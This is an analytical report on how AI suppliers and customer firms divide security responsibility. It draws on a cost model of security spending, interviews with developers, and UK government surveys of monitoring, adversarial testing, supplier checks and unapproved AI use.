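Critics of shared responsibility argue that when a provider and a customer divide security work, some of it may go undone. The FTC received 102 comments when it asked about cloud computing, and a number of commenters argued that the model is often so unclear that neither the provider nor the customer puts the necessary safeguards in place. EPIC (2023), a US privacy group, argued that most people agree on what good cloud security looks like, but that responsibility for carrying it out remains ambiguous. The same concern came up about AI at the March 2025 meeting of software security practitioners, when one participant told the others that prompt injection was their problem.

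Another criticism is that providers write the tables. *From Bare Metal to Virtual* (2018), an account of how a university supercomputing institute built its own cloud, criticises commercial providers for absolving themselves of protecting users and leaving even novices with sensitive data to manage alone. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in remarks quoted by the FTC that the burden falls on consumers and small organisations, who are "least capable of protecting themselves". A Treasury official told MeriTalk that cloud providers should "recalibrate" their shared responsibility model.

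AI suppliers have similar interests. Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM contributed to CoSAI's framework, which lists faster sales and lower support costs among its benefits for vendors. If a table assigns a task to the insurer, the supplier can point to it when the insurer complains. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations with their own list of security goals and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side, the risk where suppliers have the most to lose from scrutiny.

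CoSAI replies that having no agreed roles is worse, because the model provider then blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the limits of the model while the incident continues. Suppliers can also fairly say that they don't know which of a customer's records are sensitive. The FTC heard from experts on a panel, and read in some written comments, that the cloud can offer better baseline security than a firm's own machines, especially for small businesses.

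Safe defaults answer part of the criticism while keeping the division of responsibility. The supercomputing institute kept a shared responsibility model but set its users' machines to accept only traffic from the campus network, and prevented one project from connecting to another's machines. Users could opt out at their own risk. Gaynor, a technologist at the FTC, argued more generally that when customers keep misconfiguring a system, "human error" should be the start of an inquiry into its design, because a provider that makes part of its system secure by default protects everybody who uses it.

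The insurer's supplier could ship an assistant that, by default, opens only the sender's policy and never sends a reply without approval. The insurer could loosen either limit, but someone would have to do it deliberately, and the change would leave a record. These defaults would suit the lettings agency even better, since nobody there will read a table of 247 controls. But an insurer may switch the defaults off in the first week if its employees find them inconvenient, and a supplier can't set a sensible default for a tool it has never seen.

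### What would settle the disputed tasks

Suppliers and customers mostly disagree about who should do the tasks that either could do: filtering incoming text, setting the starting permissions, keeping full logs and warning customers that the model has changed. Economists who study accident law, following Guido Calabresi, would give each task to whichever side can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Suppose a supplier with 2,000 customers could build the one-policy limit for £200,000. If each customer built its own for £1,500, the total would be £3 million, so the supplier should build it. Each customer should work out which of its own records are sensitive, because the supplier would have to study 2,000 different businesses to do this for them. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for the disputed tasks.

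An experiment could help show how much the supplier's and the deployer's controls each reduce harm. Researchers could use the same adaptive method to attack four versions of one assistant: one with the supplier's filters and model training, one with the deployer's limits on permissions, one with both, and one with neither. If limits alone stopped nearly as many harmful actions as both measures together, the supplier's filters would matter less than the settings it offers for limiting permissions. If attackers still got through the limits in jobs that need broad access, such as looking for fraud, there would be a stronger case for holding suppliers responsible for the model. The test would also have to record how much useful work each version did, because strict limits can prevent harm by stopping the assistant from doing its job.

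Evidence could also come from ordinary use. A supplier that introduces a safer default for new customers before existing ones could compare the two groups and publish how many customers in each had incidents and how many turned the default off. For each incident, investigators could record which parties could have prevented it, what prevention would have cost each of them and what the contract required. Cyber insurers may already hold some of this information in their claims files, although a firm that never noticed an attack won't have made a claim.

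## How beliefs about responsibility affect security spending

The supplier's standard terms cap its liability at one year's fees, so the insurer would bear nearly all the cost of a serious leak. The insurer's finance director may not know this. If he assumes that the supplier would pay, he has little reason to fund tests of the assistant, and the insurer will probably not run them. If beliefs like his keep security budgets small, correcting them would be a cheap way to improve security. The opposing argument is that budgets, deadlines and competitors determine what firms spend, whatever their managers believe about suppliers.

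### From a belief to a funded control

Beliefs about responsibility affect spending by changing the loss that managers expect and whose budget the security work comes from. Managers who hold the service view expect to pay only a small share of any loss, and the work comes from the purchasing department's budget. Those who hold the software view may expect to pay all of a loss but think it unlikely, because they trust their existing controls. The work then comes from the head of IT's budget, with nothing added for AI. On the system view, somebody has to ask for money for logging and testing, the finance director has to choose that request over others, and somebody has to run whatever the director funds.

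The people who secure AI often don't control the budget. A Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Google found that security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations (*CSA and Google Cloud study finds governance maturity is strongest predictor*). Kitson (2026) reported in *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* that about 85% of chief information security officers called the safe use of AI assistants and automation a top priority for the next two years, but many felt they lacked adequate support.

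Executives and practitioners may also hold different beliefs about AI risk. ITPro's *IT teams are bullish on AI tools* reports a 2026 survey by Heimdal, a security company, in which 29% of US executives said that AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of the practitioners who deal with it. The UK figures were 18% and 11%. The practitioners could be too pessimistic, and they have a reason to want bigger budgets. But if executives decide what to fund, their beliefs affect spending much more than practitioners' beliefs do.

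### What a mistaken belief costs

Two economists at the University of Maryland built the standard model of how much a firm should spend on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start with a set of information, such as a customer list, and a probability v that an attack on it will succeed if the firm spends nothing extra. A successful attack costs the firm L. Strictly, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the example below assumes that an attack is certain. If the firm spends z on security, the probability of a breach falls to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection each pound buys. The firm should choose z to make the total of its expected loss and its spending as small as possible:

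vL/(αz + 1) + z

Each pound buys less protection than the one before. The firm should stop when the next pound would reduce the expected loss by exactly one pound, which happens when αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1. Solving this for z gives the best spend:

z\* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first pound saves no more than it costs, and the firm should spend nothing.

In an invented example, the insurer has a 40% chance of a breach that would cost it £2 million, and α is 0.00001. The first £100,000 of security spending would halve the chance of a breach, and halving it again would take another £200,000. Since αvL is 8, the first pound reduces the expected loss by £8. The best spend is (√8 − 1)/0.00001, or about £183,000. This cuts the chance of a breach to 14% and the total expected cost, including the spending, from £800,000 to about £466,000.

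Now suppose that the finance director thinks the supplier would bear 75% of the loss, when in fact the insurer would bear the full £2 million. He uses £500,000 for L, and the formula gives a spend of about £41,000. If he puts the supplier's share at 87.5% or more, he spends nothing. At 90%, for example, he uses £200,000 and αvL falls to 0.8.

| Share of the loss he thinks the supplier bears | Spending | True chance of a breach | True expected loss | True total expected cost |
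|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct) | £183,000 | 14% | £283,000 | £466,000 |
| 75% | £41,000 | 28% | £566,000 | £607,000 |
| 90% | £0 | 40% | £800,000 | £800,000 |

The software view can lead to the same underspending. If the head of IT expects to bear the whole loss but thinks existing controls have already cut the chance of a breach to 10%, she will also recommend £41,000, because the formula depends only on v multiplied by L. The system view can lead to overspending. If the chance is really 10% and the insurer budgets for 40%, it spends £183,000 where £41,000 would have been enough, and its total expected cost is about £71,000 higher than necessary.

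### When spending nothing is right

The service view leads to the right budget when the insurer's own spending achieves very little. If α is 0.000001, the insurer would need to spend £1 million to halve the chance of a breach, which would save it only £400,000. Even the first pound saves only 80p, so the best budget is zero. A finance director who spent nothing because they thought the supplier would pay for a breach would have set the right budget despite misunderstanding the contract. The insurer would still face an expected loss of £800,000, which is a reason to look for a better supplier, negotiate a higher cap or give the assistant less to do.

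Nobody has measured α for an AI assistant, and it surely differs from one control to another. The insurer can't retrain a rented model. But if it wrote the application itself, a developer might need only a few days to restrict the assistant to the sender's own policy, which would remove much of the danger. So the insurer could be right to leave securing the model to the supplier and still be making a mistake if it spends nothing on permissions.

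A firm can also pay its supplier to do the work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supplier that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The supplier and the firms can both invest in making the AI model safer, and each firm bargains with the supplier over its fee. The paper assumes that the supplier has no liability for accidents and loses no reputation over them, so its only incentive to invest is what customers will pay. The paper is more about safety training than security, but a similar arrangement could exist for security. A firm with no budget for AI security may therefore still be paying for some of it through its subscription.

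### Limits of the model

Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to work out the probability of an attack or of its success. A different guess about α could change the insurer's answer from £183,000 to nothing. The model is more useful for showing how a mistake affects spending than for setting a budget.

It also leaves out set-up costs, which make mistaken beliefs matter more. Suppose the insurer must pay for a logging system before any of its spending reduces risk. If it thinks the supplier bears 75% of the loss, it expects to gain only about £17,000 from spending the best amount, so a set-up cost of £20,000 would lead it to spend nothing. If it understood the contract, it would expect to gain £334,000 and would pay the £20,000.

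Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, but real attackers look for easy targets and may attack a firm more often if it spends nothing on security. They assume that the firm cares only about average costs, which doesn't suit a small firm that a single breach could bankrupt. They also assume that enough spending can bring the chance of a breach close to zero, which is untrue of prompt injection in current models.

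Their best-known result is that a firm should never spend more on security than about 37% of its expected loss. With the formula used here, the ceiling is 25%, and the insurer's £183,000 is 23% of the expected loss. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians later extended the 37% rule to many other cases, while other researchers found cases where it fails.

Under another of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, very vulnerable information is too expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and α at 0.00001, the firm should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. A firm whose AI system is above the upper limit might do better not to deploy it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses both how much AI to use and how much to spend on protecting it. Withdrawing a connector can reduce risk without appearing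 in a security budget.

The most important omission from Gordon and Loeb's model for this question is disagreement inside the firm. They acknowledge that they haven't modelled conflicts of interest between senior managers and the chief information security officer. The firm in their model acts on a single belief, unlike the firms in Heimdal's survey.

### The case that incentives and capacity decide

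A finance director who understood the contract might also spend £41,000. Suppose that most of the harm from a leak falls on the insurer's customers, who spend months dealing with fraud and never claim compensation. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that separates a firm's own losses from those it causes to others. If the insurer would bear only £500,000 of a £2 million loss, a purely self-interested insurer would spend £41,000, like the mistaken one. A researcher who saw only the spending could not tell which insurer had misunderstood the contract. A letter explaining the contract might persuade the mistaken insurer to spend more, but the self-interested one would need a fine, a lawsuit or a stricter contract.

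*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to everyone involved in an AI system. If several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule that spares one of them any loss encourages that party to invest too little. The employee who approves the last step is exposed to loss, while whoever designed the part that retrieved the wrong record is not. Career incentives inside a firm may have the same effect if a manager gets the credit for launching an assistant and someone else is held responsible for the leak.

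Capacity also limits firms that want to spend more. Average growth in security budgets fell from 8% in 2024 to 4% in 2025 (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). The consultancy ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found an average budget rise of 5% in 2026, though 58% of respondents said their budgets were too small for AI-related risks. Few security managers would say they had enough money, so that answer is weak evidence by itself.

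Extra money for AI may not go towards securing it. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) links new spending to demand for AI capabilities, which suggests that at least some of the money buys AI tools for the security team.

A firm's security spending may shape its beliefs about who is responsible for security. A manager who can't afford testing has a good reason to decide that testing is the supplier's job. Surveys would then find that firms holding this view spend less, even if the view had no effect on spending. Comparing firms that buy AI with firms that build it wouldn't show whether the view affects spending, because the two groups also differ in money and staff.

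This account does not easily explain why organisations skip security measures that cost almost nothing. The lettings agency can keep its assistant off the shared drive for free, apart from some inconvenience, so a lack of money doesn't explain why it would connect the two. Incentives also work partly through beliefs. A fine for neglecting a duty has little effect on a manager who thinks the duty is the supplier's.

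### What developers put first

The best recent evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 35 IBM developers who worked on user-facing AI agents in areas such as customer support and IT. Each developer filled in a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to their product, then ranked five that the researchers had picked at random from the relevant ones and explained the order. Each developer also mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, and the controls the team had used.

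The developers mostly ranked risks by what could damage the product's success. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent do its job worse, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how bad a failure would be once the product was in use, and 11 whether it would break the law or other rules. One prioritised leaks of personal data to outside tools because clients always worried about them. A supplier's developers may therefore take a risk more seriously if buyers such as the insurer keep asking about it.

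Their reasons for holding back fit the incentive and capacity account well. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering effort of adding and maintaining controls. Twelve said that controls made the agent less useful, ten that the work competed with business priorities, and nine that they were short of time. One said that the team had "prioritized other functionalities first".

Responsibility also affected how developers prioritised risks. Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited ownership of risks that were in parts built by other teams or fell outside what they saw as their role. One would make the agent as reproducible as possible but considered anything beyond that "basically the organization's responsibility". Another depended on a tool with a vulnerability that the tool's team would not fix because it was "not a priority for them". The first developer limited their work because of how they saw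 their job, while the second saw the problem but had no authority over it. Developers who trusted their model and tools also tended to give the related risks a lower priority.

All of these developers worked for one company and had already dealt with risks in AI agents, so they were probably more alert to those risks than most developers. The figures show how many people raised a point, which is a poor guide to how much it affected their work. Lee and colleagues also studied people who build AI systems, and a finance director at a company that buys them may think quite differently.

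In an older study, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) found similar obstacles when they interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing site, about attacks on machine-learning models. Only one had deliberately tested a model for vulnerability to attack, and none monitored models for attacks. One said that projects "are squeezed into very short time intervals", leaving no time or energy for defences. Another thought that protecting a model properly would take three or four experts and "millions of dollars a year". A participant who forecast government finances said that a bank would refuse a defence that made its model less accurate, because accuracy was worth money.

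In a study by Mink and colleagues, nobody was clearly in charge of protecting the models from attack. Participants assigned the job to the security programmer, the IT department, web developers or the company's owner, and one said "It's not my problem, actually". The data scientists and security staff seldom worked together. One participant at a bank had never shared a project with the security team, but trusted it to stop an attack on the models and said, "In terms of security, I think we are covered". Mink and colleagues considered this confidence mistaken because the bank's clients could send inputs to the models.

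That participant's belief seems to have had some effect, since someone who feels covered won't ask for money. But the interviewers asked people what stood in the way of defences, and it is more comfortable to blame deadlines than to admit thinking the problem wasn't real. The participants also worked on predictive models, such as sales forecasts, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. A few participants acted with no incentive at all, including one who removed private information from a dataset without being asked.

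### Pressure to approve AI

Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision makers had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said the need to keep up with competitors and internal demand had overridden them. Another version of the announcement, TrendAI's *Organisations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), adds that Sapio Research ran the survey in 23 countries. The two versions agree about the pressure but differ on some other results, including the share of respondents with only moderate confidence in their understanding of AI law, which is 64% in one and 55% in the other.

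These people already had concerns, so a leaflet about AI risk would probably not have changed their decisions. This counts against the idea that mistaken beliefs are the main problem, although whoever put pressure on them may still have held the service view. The survey counts anyone who had felt such pressure, whether or not they gave in to it or cut a control. Trend Micro also sells AI security products, so it benefits from the impression that firms are neglecting AI security.

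Firms do sometimes act on their concerns. In another vendor's survey, by Aikido Security, 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year, according to ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects*. This is compatible with firms approving tools under pressure, since they can withdraw them later. Neither survey's results link the pressure or the halted projects to who respondents thought was responsible for security.

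### How to separate belief from incentive

An experiment could change what firms believe about their responsibility without changing what they can afford. Researchers could recruit 1,200 firms that use an AI assistant connected to their own records and randomly assign them to four groups of 300. Two groups would receive a letter based on their own contract, explaining which security tasks are theirs and how much of a loss they would bear. The other two would receive a letter of the same length with general advice on AI security, to control for the effect of being reminded about the subject. One group in each pair would also get a voucher for a free security test and help acting on the results.

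If the letter about the contract led more firms to act, mistaken beliefs would have been holding them back. If only the voucher made a difference, the obstacle would have been a lack of capacity. Some firms might act only if they got both.

The researchers should use invoices, system settings and test reports to check what firms did, because firms can overstate it in their own accounts. Before and after the letter, they should also separately ask the person who approves the budget and the person who runs security who would pay for a leak. If the answers didn't change, the letter hadn't worked as intended, and its effect on spending would be weak evidence about beliefs.

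With 300 firms in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 18% in the share of firms that restricted their assistant's access. Recruiting them would be hard, because at the 9% response rate of DSIT's telephone survey, researchers would need to approach more than 13,000 firms that use AI in this way.

The voucher tests capacity. The EU AI Act may let researchers test incentives, because from December 2027 its high-risk duties will cover AI that prices health insurance but not AI that prices car insurance. Researchers could compare security spending on the two kinds of system before and after that date. If spending rose more for health insurance while managers' answers about responsibility stayed the same, the threat of a fine would be a more likely cause than a change in beliefs. The new duties could also change those beliefs, so researchers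 would have to first survey managers well before insurers start preparing for the deadline.

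## What surveys show about monitoring, testing and supplier checks

No experiment has tested whether a firm's view of AI affects its security practice, so the best evidence comes from surveys of what firms say they do. Two UK government surveys are especially useful because DSIT published the questions along with the answers. Neither measured firms' views of AI directly. The nearest substitute is how a firm acquired its AI, because a firm that subscribes to a finished product has more reason to think the supplier handles security than a firm with its own developers does.

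### Buyers and builders in early 2024

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) is based on telephone interviews with 350 UK businesses in January and February 2024, of which 239 used AI and 111 planned to. The interviewers asked for the person responsible for cyber security. Of the firms using AI, 40% said they had security practices explicitly for it, 47% said they had none, and 13% didn't know.

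Of the firms that had bought off-the-shelf AI, 31% had AI-specific practices, compared with 63% of those that had paid somebody else to develop AI for them. Theَ second group included only 35 firms, about 22 of which had such practices, so the true share among similar firms could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 77%. Firms that had developed AI in-house were about as likely as average to have AI-specific practices.

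The gap between buyers and outsourcers is what one would expect if the service view discouraged firms from doing their own security work. The in-house result doesn't fit this explanation, because a firm that wrote its own application has no supplier to leave security to. Its developers may have thought that ordinary security was enough, like many of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed. Outsourcing may also encourage security regardless of anyone's beliefs, because a firm that commissions a system needs a specification and a contract, and the lawyers or the contractor may raise the subject.

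Business size could also explain part of the gap between buyers and outsourcers. Only 31% of micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, had AI-specific practices. They were also less likely to outsource the development of language AI (5%, against 14% overall) and more likely to buy ready-made image software (78%, against 60%). DSIT did not compare buyers and outsourcers of the same size.

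The groups also overlap. The questionnaire in DSIT's accompanying technical report shows that interviewers asked separately how the firm had acquired each type of AI, and 36% of users had two or more types. A firm that bought a chatbot and commissioned a forecasting system would count as both a buyer and an outsourcer. Firms most often outsourced development of AI-related hardware, such as specialised chips, so some of the 35 may have commissioned equipment that has little in common with an assistant that reads email.

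The sample is also a problem, and DSIT warns that the results don't represent UK business as a whole. Only 3% of the 10,924 businesses that interviewers called took part, though many of the others had no plans to use AI and so didn't qualify. DSIT recruited extra medium and large firms, which made up 30% of the sample but make up about 3% of UK employers. It didn't weight the answers to correct for this because, with so few interviews, the weights would have been too large. The firms that took part also seem to have been unusually careful about security. A third had commissioned or carried out a penetration test in the past year, compared with 11% in the government's general cyber security survey for 2023. The share of all AI-using firms with AI-specific practices was therefore probably below 40%.

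### What firms meant by a practice

Interviewers asked the 150 firms that had or planned AI-specific practices what those practices were. The most common answer was "don't know" (29%), followed by firewalls for AI (27%) and making sure that personal data did not reach third parties (19%). Fewer firms mentioned an external provider (9%), passwords (7%) or policies on use (7%).

The answer "firewalls for AI" could mean a filter on what goes into a model or the firm's existing firewall. Another 5% named AI products that detect attacks on a network, which don't secure the firm's own AI. None of the published categories covers recording what an AI system does, testing it by attacking it or checking its supplier. A firm could therefore have truthfully said yes to the question about AI-specific practices without having any of these three controls.

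Firms with AI-specific practices were also more likely to have general security measures. Of these firms, 87% had a formal cyber security policy, against 72% of the whole sample, and 83% had a business continuity plan that covered cyber security, against 67%. The software view predicts this pattern, since a firm with a working security programme can extend it to AI. But the same pattern would appear if some respondents answered yes to all of these questions to seem well organised.

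### Firms with no considered view

Interviewers also asked the roughly 140 firms without AI-specific practices why they had none. The most common reasons, as DSIT categorised them, were that the firm had not considered the matter or didn't know enough about it (14%), and that it did not use AI for anything sensitive (14%). Another 11% said AI wasn't widely used enough to need special measures, and 10% said their general cyber security practices covered it.

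Only the last of these clearly expresses the software view, and it represents about 14 firms. DSIT did not list reliance on the supplier among the main reasons. A firm that says its AI handles nothing sensitive is judging what is at stake, and a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements may be right about that. The answer doesn't show who the firm thinks should act if it later connects the chatbot to its customer records.

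When asked whether they expected any specific security features in AI companies' models and systems, 39% of the 350 firms said no and 33% were unsure. Data protection and privacy was the most common expectation, at 11%, while 2% mentioned protection against hacking. Among buyers of off-the-shelf tools, 17% expected data protection.

It is odd that 72% named nothing if firms had consciously handed security to their suppliers, because people who pay for a service usually have some idea of what it includes. But the question was open and came without warning during a 15-minute phone call. A manager who trusts Microsoft completely might be unable to name a security feature, and the insurer's head of IT might struggle to name one for the payroll company. The 72% are probably a mixture of people who vaguely trust their suppliers and people who had never thought about it, and neither group could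 have checked a supplier against requirements they couldn't name.

If a firm has misread its contract, a letter explaining who pays for a leak corrects the mistake. A firm that has never considered who pays may first need someone to ask what its AI system can access.

### Official figures for late 2025

More recent figures come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Ipsos interviewed 2,112 randomly selected businesses for the survey between August and December 2025, and weighted their answers to match UK employers by size, sector and region. Of these businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Across these three groups, 24% had specific cyber security practices to manage the risks of AI, which is about 7% of all businesses.

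The 24% here and the 40% in the earlier survey measure different things, so the lower figure does not show that AI security got worse.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Firms already using AI | Firms using, adopting or considering AI |
| Industries | Seven groups, chosen for high AI use or critical services | Nearly all private industries |
| Weighting | None, with extra medium and large firms | Weighted to match UK employers |
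| Question | Practices explicitly about the AI the firm deploys | Practices to manage the risks of using AI |
| Answers recorded | Yes, no or don't know | Yes; no, but may within 12 months; no, with no plans; don't know |
| Share saying yes | 40% | 24% |

Including firms that are only considering AI lowers the percentage, because they have nothing to secure yet. If every firm with AI practices had already adopted AI, the share among adopters would be 24 × 31 ÷ 21, or about 35%. This is the maximum, and the true share is probably lower. It could still be an improvement on early 2024, because nobody knows what the earlier figure would have been with a representative sample.

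DSIT's report also describes 38% of the firms as planning to introduce AI practices within a year. According to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report, these firms had agreed only that they "may implement" them. The difference matters because in the early 2024 survey, half of the firms planning to use AI said they would have AI-specific practices once it was running, compared with the 40% of existing users who had them.

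Only 7% of the businesses sampled for the later survey took part, or 13% after allowing for ineligible firms and wrong numbers. By a rough calculation, the 24% could be about four points too high or too low. The Office for Statistics Regulation judged the survey clear and insightful in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), but told DSIT to state its margins of error more plainly. Ipsos didn't ask how firms had acquired their AI, so the results don't show whether the gap between buyers and outsourcers has lasted.

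Interviews with 44 of the organisations showed how confused people could be about AI. One charity preferred "closed-source AI" because it thought this kept its data internal. However, a closed-source model is one the developer doesn't publish, and it usually runs on a supplier's computers. A downloadable model on the charity's own machines would have come closer to what it wanted. The charity may have meant a business account with better privacy terms, but if it misunderstood where its data goes, it could choose the wrong controls. A large travel company wanted the government to set a standard framework for AI, apparently unaware that the government had published its code on AI security earlier that year.

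### Monitoring

DSIT did not ask in either survey whether firms monitor their AI, test it with deliberate attacks or check its supplier. The 24% still suggests an upper limit, because a firm that does any of these things specifically for AI would presumably say that it has AI practices. The share doing any one of them is likely to be well below 24%, since few firms in the earlier survey could describe a practice that fitted.

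Firms' general security practices give some idea of what they could extend to AI. In late 2025, 32% of businesses used security monitoring tools, and about as many monitored user activity (DSIT gives 30% in its summary and 33% in a table). At least one of the two was in place at 48% of all businesses and 91% of large ones. The insurer, with 400 staff, counts as large and almost certainly does at least one. But such tools may not detect a hijacked assistant, because it uses its own account.

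Many smaller firms outsource their cyber security, including 64% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees and 70% of those with 50 to 249. One chief executive said that the IT provider "ultimately" has "the final say in control". So the important mental model at the lettings agency may be that of a technician at its IT provider, whom Ipsos never interviewed. The agency could believe that its IT provider secures the AI, while the provider believes that the AI supplier does.

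Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues spoke to managers at Australian infrastructure organisations. These organisations monitored staff use of AI unusually well, and one could see which people were using which tools. Many preferred monitoring to blocking the tools because they feared a ban would drive staff to personal phones, where the organisation could not see what they were doing or talk to them about it. Some showed staff a warning screen before they reached a chatbot.

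An organisation that says it monitors AI may be monitoring its staff rather than its AI systems. That kind of monitoring wouldn't detect a customer's email that gets an insurer's approved assistant to open the wrong policy.

### Adversarial testing

In late 2025, 13% of businesses had carried out a penetration test in the past year and 18% a vulnerability audit. Only some of those firms used AI, and there is no figure for how many included it in the test. Ipsos asked what the audits covered and offered three options: whether the firm had a cyber security strategy, whether cyber security was part of its governance and whether board members discussed it. A firm could meet all three without testing how its AI handles hostile emails.

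A standard penetration test may examine the server that runs the insurer's application and the login page that employees use. The testers have little reason to attack the model through customers' emails unless somebody asks them to. The insurer could then truthfully report that it tests its systems every year, even though nobody had tested the model this way. AI security companies commonly sell penetration tests, so if few firms buy them, a lack of supply is probably not the main reason.

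The difference between firms' general testing and their AI practices also depends on which firms use AI. Large businesses are more likely than small ones to have adopted AI (45% had, against 21% of all businesses), and they have more money for testing. If a survey found more testing among AI users, researchers would need to compare firms of similar size before attributing the difference to AI.

### Supplier checks

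Supplier checks are rarer than monitoring. Only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the cyber security risks of their immediate suppliers, and 6% those of their wider supply chain. Large firms were again more likely to have done so. Among them, 48% had reviewed their immediate suppliers and 24% their wider supply chain, compared with 22% and 10% of small firms. Ipsos asked about suppliers of every kind, so a firm that had checked its cleaning contractor's access to the building's network could say yes.

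In 2025, 41% of large businesses required at least some suppliers to hold a recognised certificate, up from 21% a year earlier. One large property company had begun requiring new suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a UK certificate that includes an external technical check, because it didn't want to rely on suppliers' own accounts. Like SOC 2 reports, these certificates cover a supplier's general security, not whether its AI assistant follows instructions from outsiders.

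Firms sometimes bought systems despite knowing about a weakness. A manager at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm pointed out that a new customer database did not support multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The firm adopted it anyway. The manager seems to have understood the problem, but somebody else made the decision.

Ipsos also asked what part cyber security plays when firms buy new software. The most popular answer, chosen by 38%, was that security isn't a major concern because they buy from established or large companies and so "we feel we are protected", which is very close to the service view. Another 22% considered security to a large extent and 20% to some extent, while 12% didn't consider it and 7% didn't know. Among large businesses, 69% considered it to a large extent.

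This is the best available evidence that the service view is common, although it covers software in general and only when firms are buying it. The answer also combines a reason with a conclusion, so a firm that prefers established suppliers but still checks them would have had no answer that fully matched its view. If 38% of firms take this attitude to software, the service view of AI is probably at least as common among firms that have thought about AI, because buyers know less about AI than about other software.

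Installing updates quickly is also part of managing the supply chain. Only 34% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, though 73% of large businesses did. Attackers exploited the LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours.

### AI that the organisation didn't approve

A firm can't monitor, test or check the supplier of an AI system it doesn't know about. Only one of the 27 organisations in the Australian interviews reported having no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking tools early. One participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of staff used it, and another said that anyone who denied having it was "probably dreaming". These are managers' guesses, but the managers work in heavily regulated industries, where one might expect tighter control than at the lettings agency.

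Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and help with code. They had often started before the organisation offered an approved tool, and many continued afterwards because they thought the public ones were better or easier to get. Some had uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions. In one case staff breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Managers tended to regard the incidents as minor, and one called them "real benign stuff". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think the lack of visible harm leads organisations to tolerate the practice until it becomes normal.

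Shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, extended to technically skilled staff, including administrators with the right to install anything on the network. In one organisation, employees built their own systems for searching internal documents with a language model, and management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Such a system could have broad access to company files without appearing in any inventory, and the organisation would have no supplier to hold responsible for it.

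Approved tools could cause similar problems when staff used them in ways nobody had assessed. One participant worried that an AI analysis could reveal a colleague's salary without breaking any access rule. If an employee has permission to open a file but would never find it, the file is fairly safe until an assistant searches everything the employee can open. The head of IT at the insurer could give the assistant the same permissions as its user, as a conventional review would recommend, and still expose salaries.

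Many of these organisations required staff to take training on AI and sensitive data, but it rarely mentioned shadow AI. Managers reported no unapproved AI agents. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the same managers had been late to discover other home-made systems. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks. They inferred some of the risks from gaps in controls, and the idea that employees might steal data through a chatbot came from one participant.

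Shadow AI makes the official figures harder to trust. In the UK survey, 45% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to their organisation. That may be true of many builders and cafés, but respondents can report only what they know, and in the smallest firms just 3% of them had a job in IT. A respondent could tell Ipsos in good faith that AI is irrelevant while the firm's bookkeeper pastes invoices into a chatbot.

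### Leaders' answers and practitioners' answers

Even when a firm knows about its AI, the results also depend on who answers. In Heimdal's survey, executives were more likely than practitioners to think AI risk was under control, especially in the US. A survey of executives would therefore probably show more control than a survey of security staff at the same firms, even if everyone answered honestly.

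DSIT's surveys include both senior managers and people who answer on their behalf. In smaller firms the person responsible for cyber security tends to be part of senior management and can report their own views. In larger ones it may be an IT manager, who has to guess what the directors think. All the large businesses in the late 2025 survey said cyber security was a high priority for senior management, but only about half had reviewed their immediate suppliers, and more than a quarter had no policy of installing updates within 14 days.

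Commercial surveys come from companies that sell security, such as Heimdal and Trend Micro, which benefit if readers conclude that AI is out of control. Their samples also differ from the government's. Trend Micro's survey averaged about 160 respondents per country, too few to describe the businesses of any one country. According to DSIT's technical report, other cyber security surveys often leave out firms with fewer than 50 employees or rely on online panels.

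Vendors' surveys can still be useful for comparing groups that answered the same questionnaire. If executives and practitioners both answered it, a bias towards alarming answers should affect both, and the gap between them would remain informative. The gap would mean less if the two groups worked at different firms. It would be better to interview both at each firm and check whether they agree on who secures the AI.

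### What companies tell their shareholders

Annual reports are another source. UK companies must describe their main risks in them, and unlike answers in a phone interview, what they publish has legal consequences for directors. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), funded by the UK AI Security Institute, used a language model to sort passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

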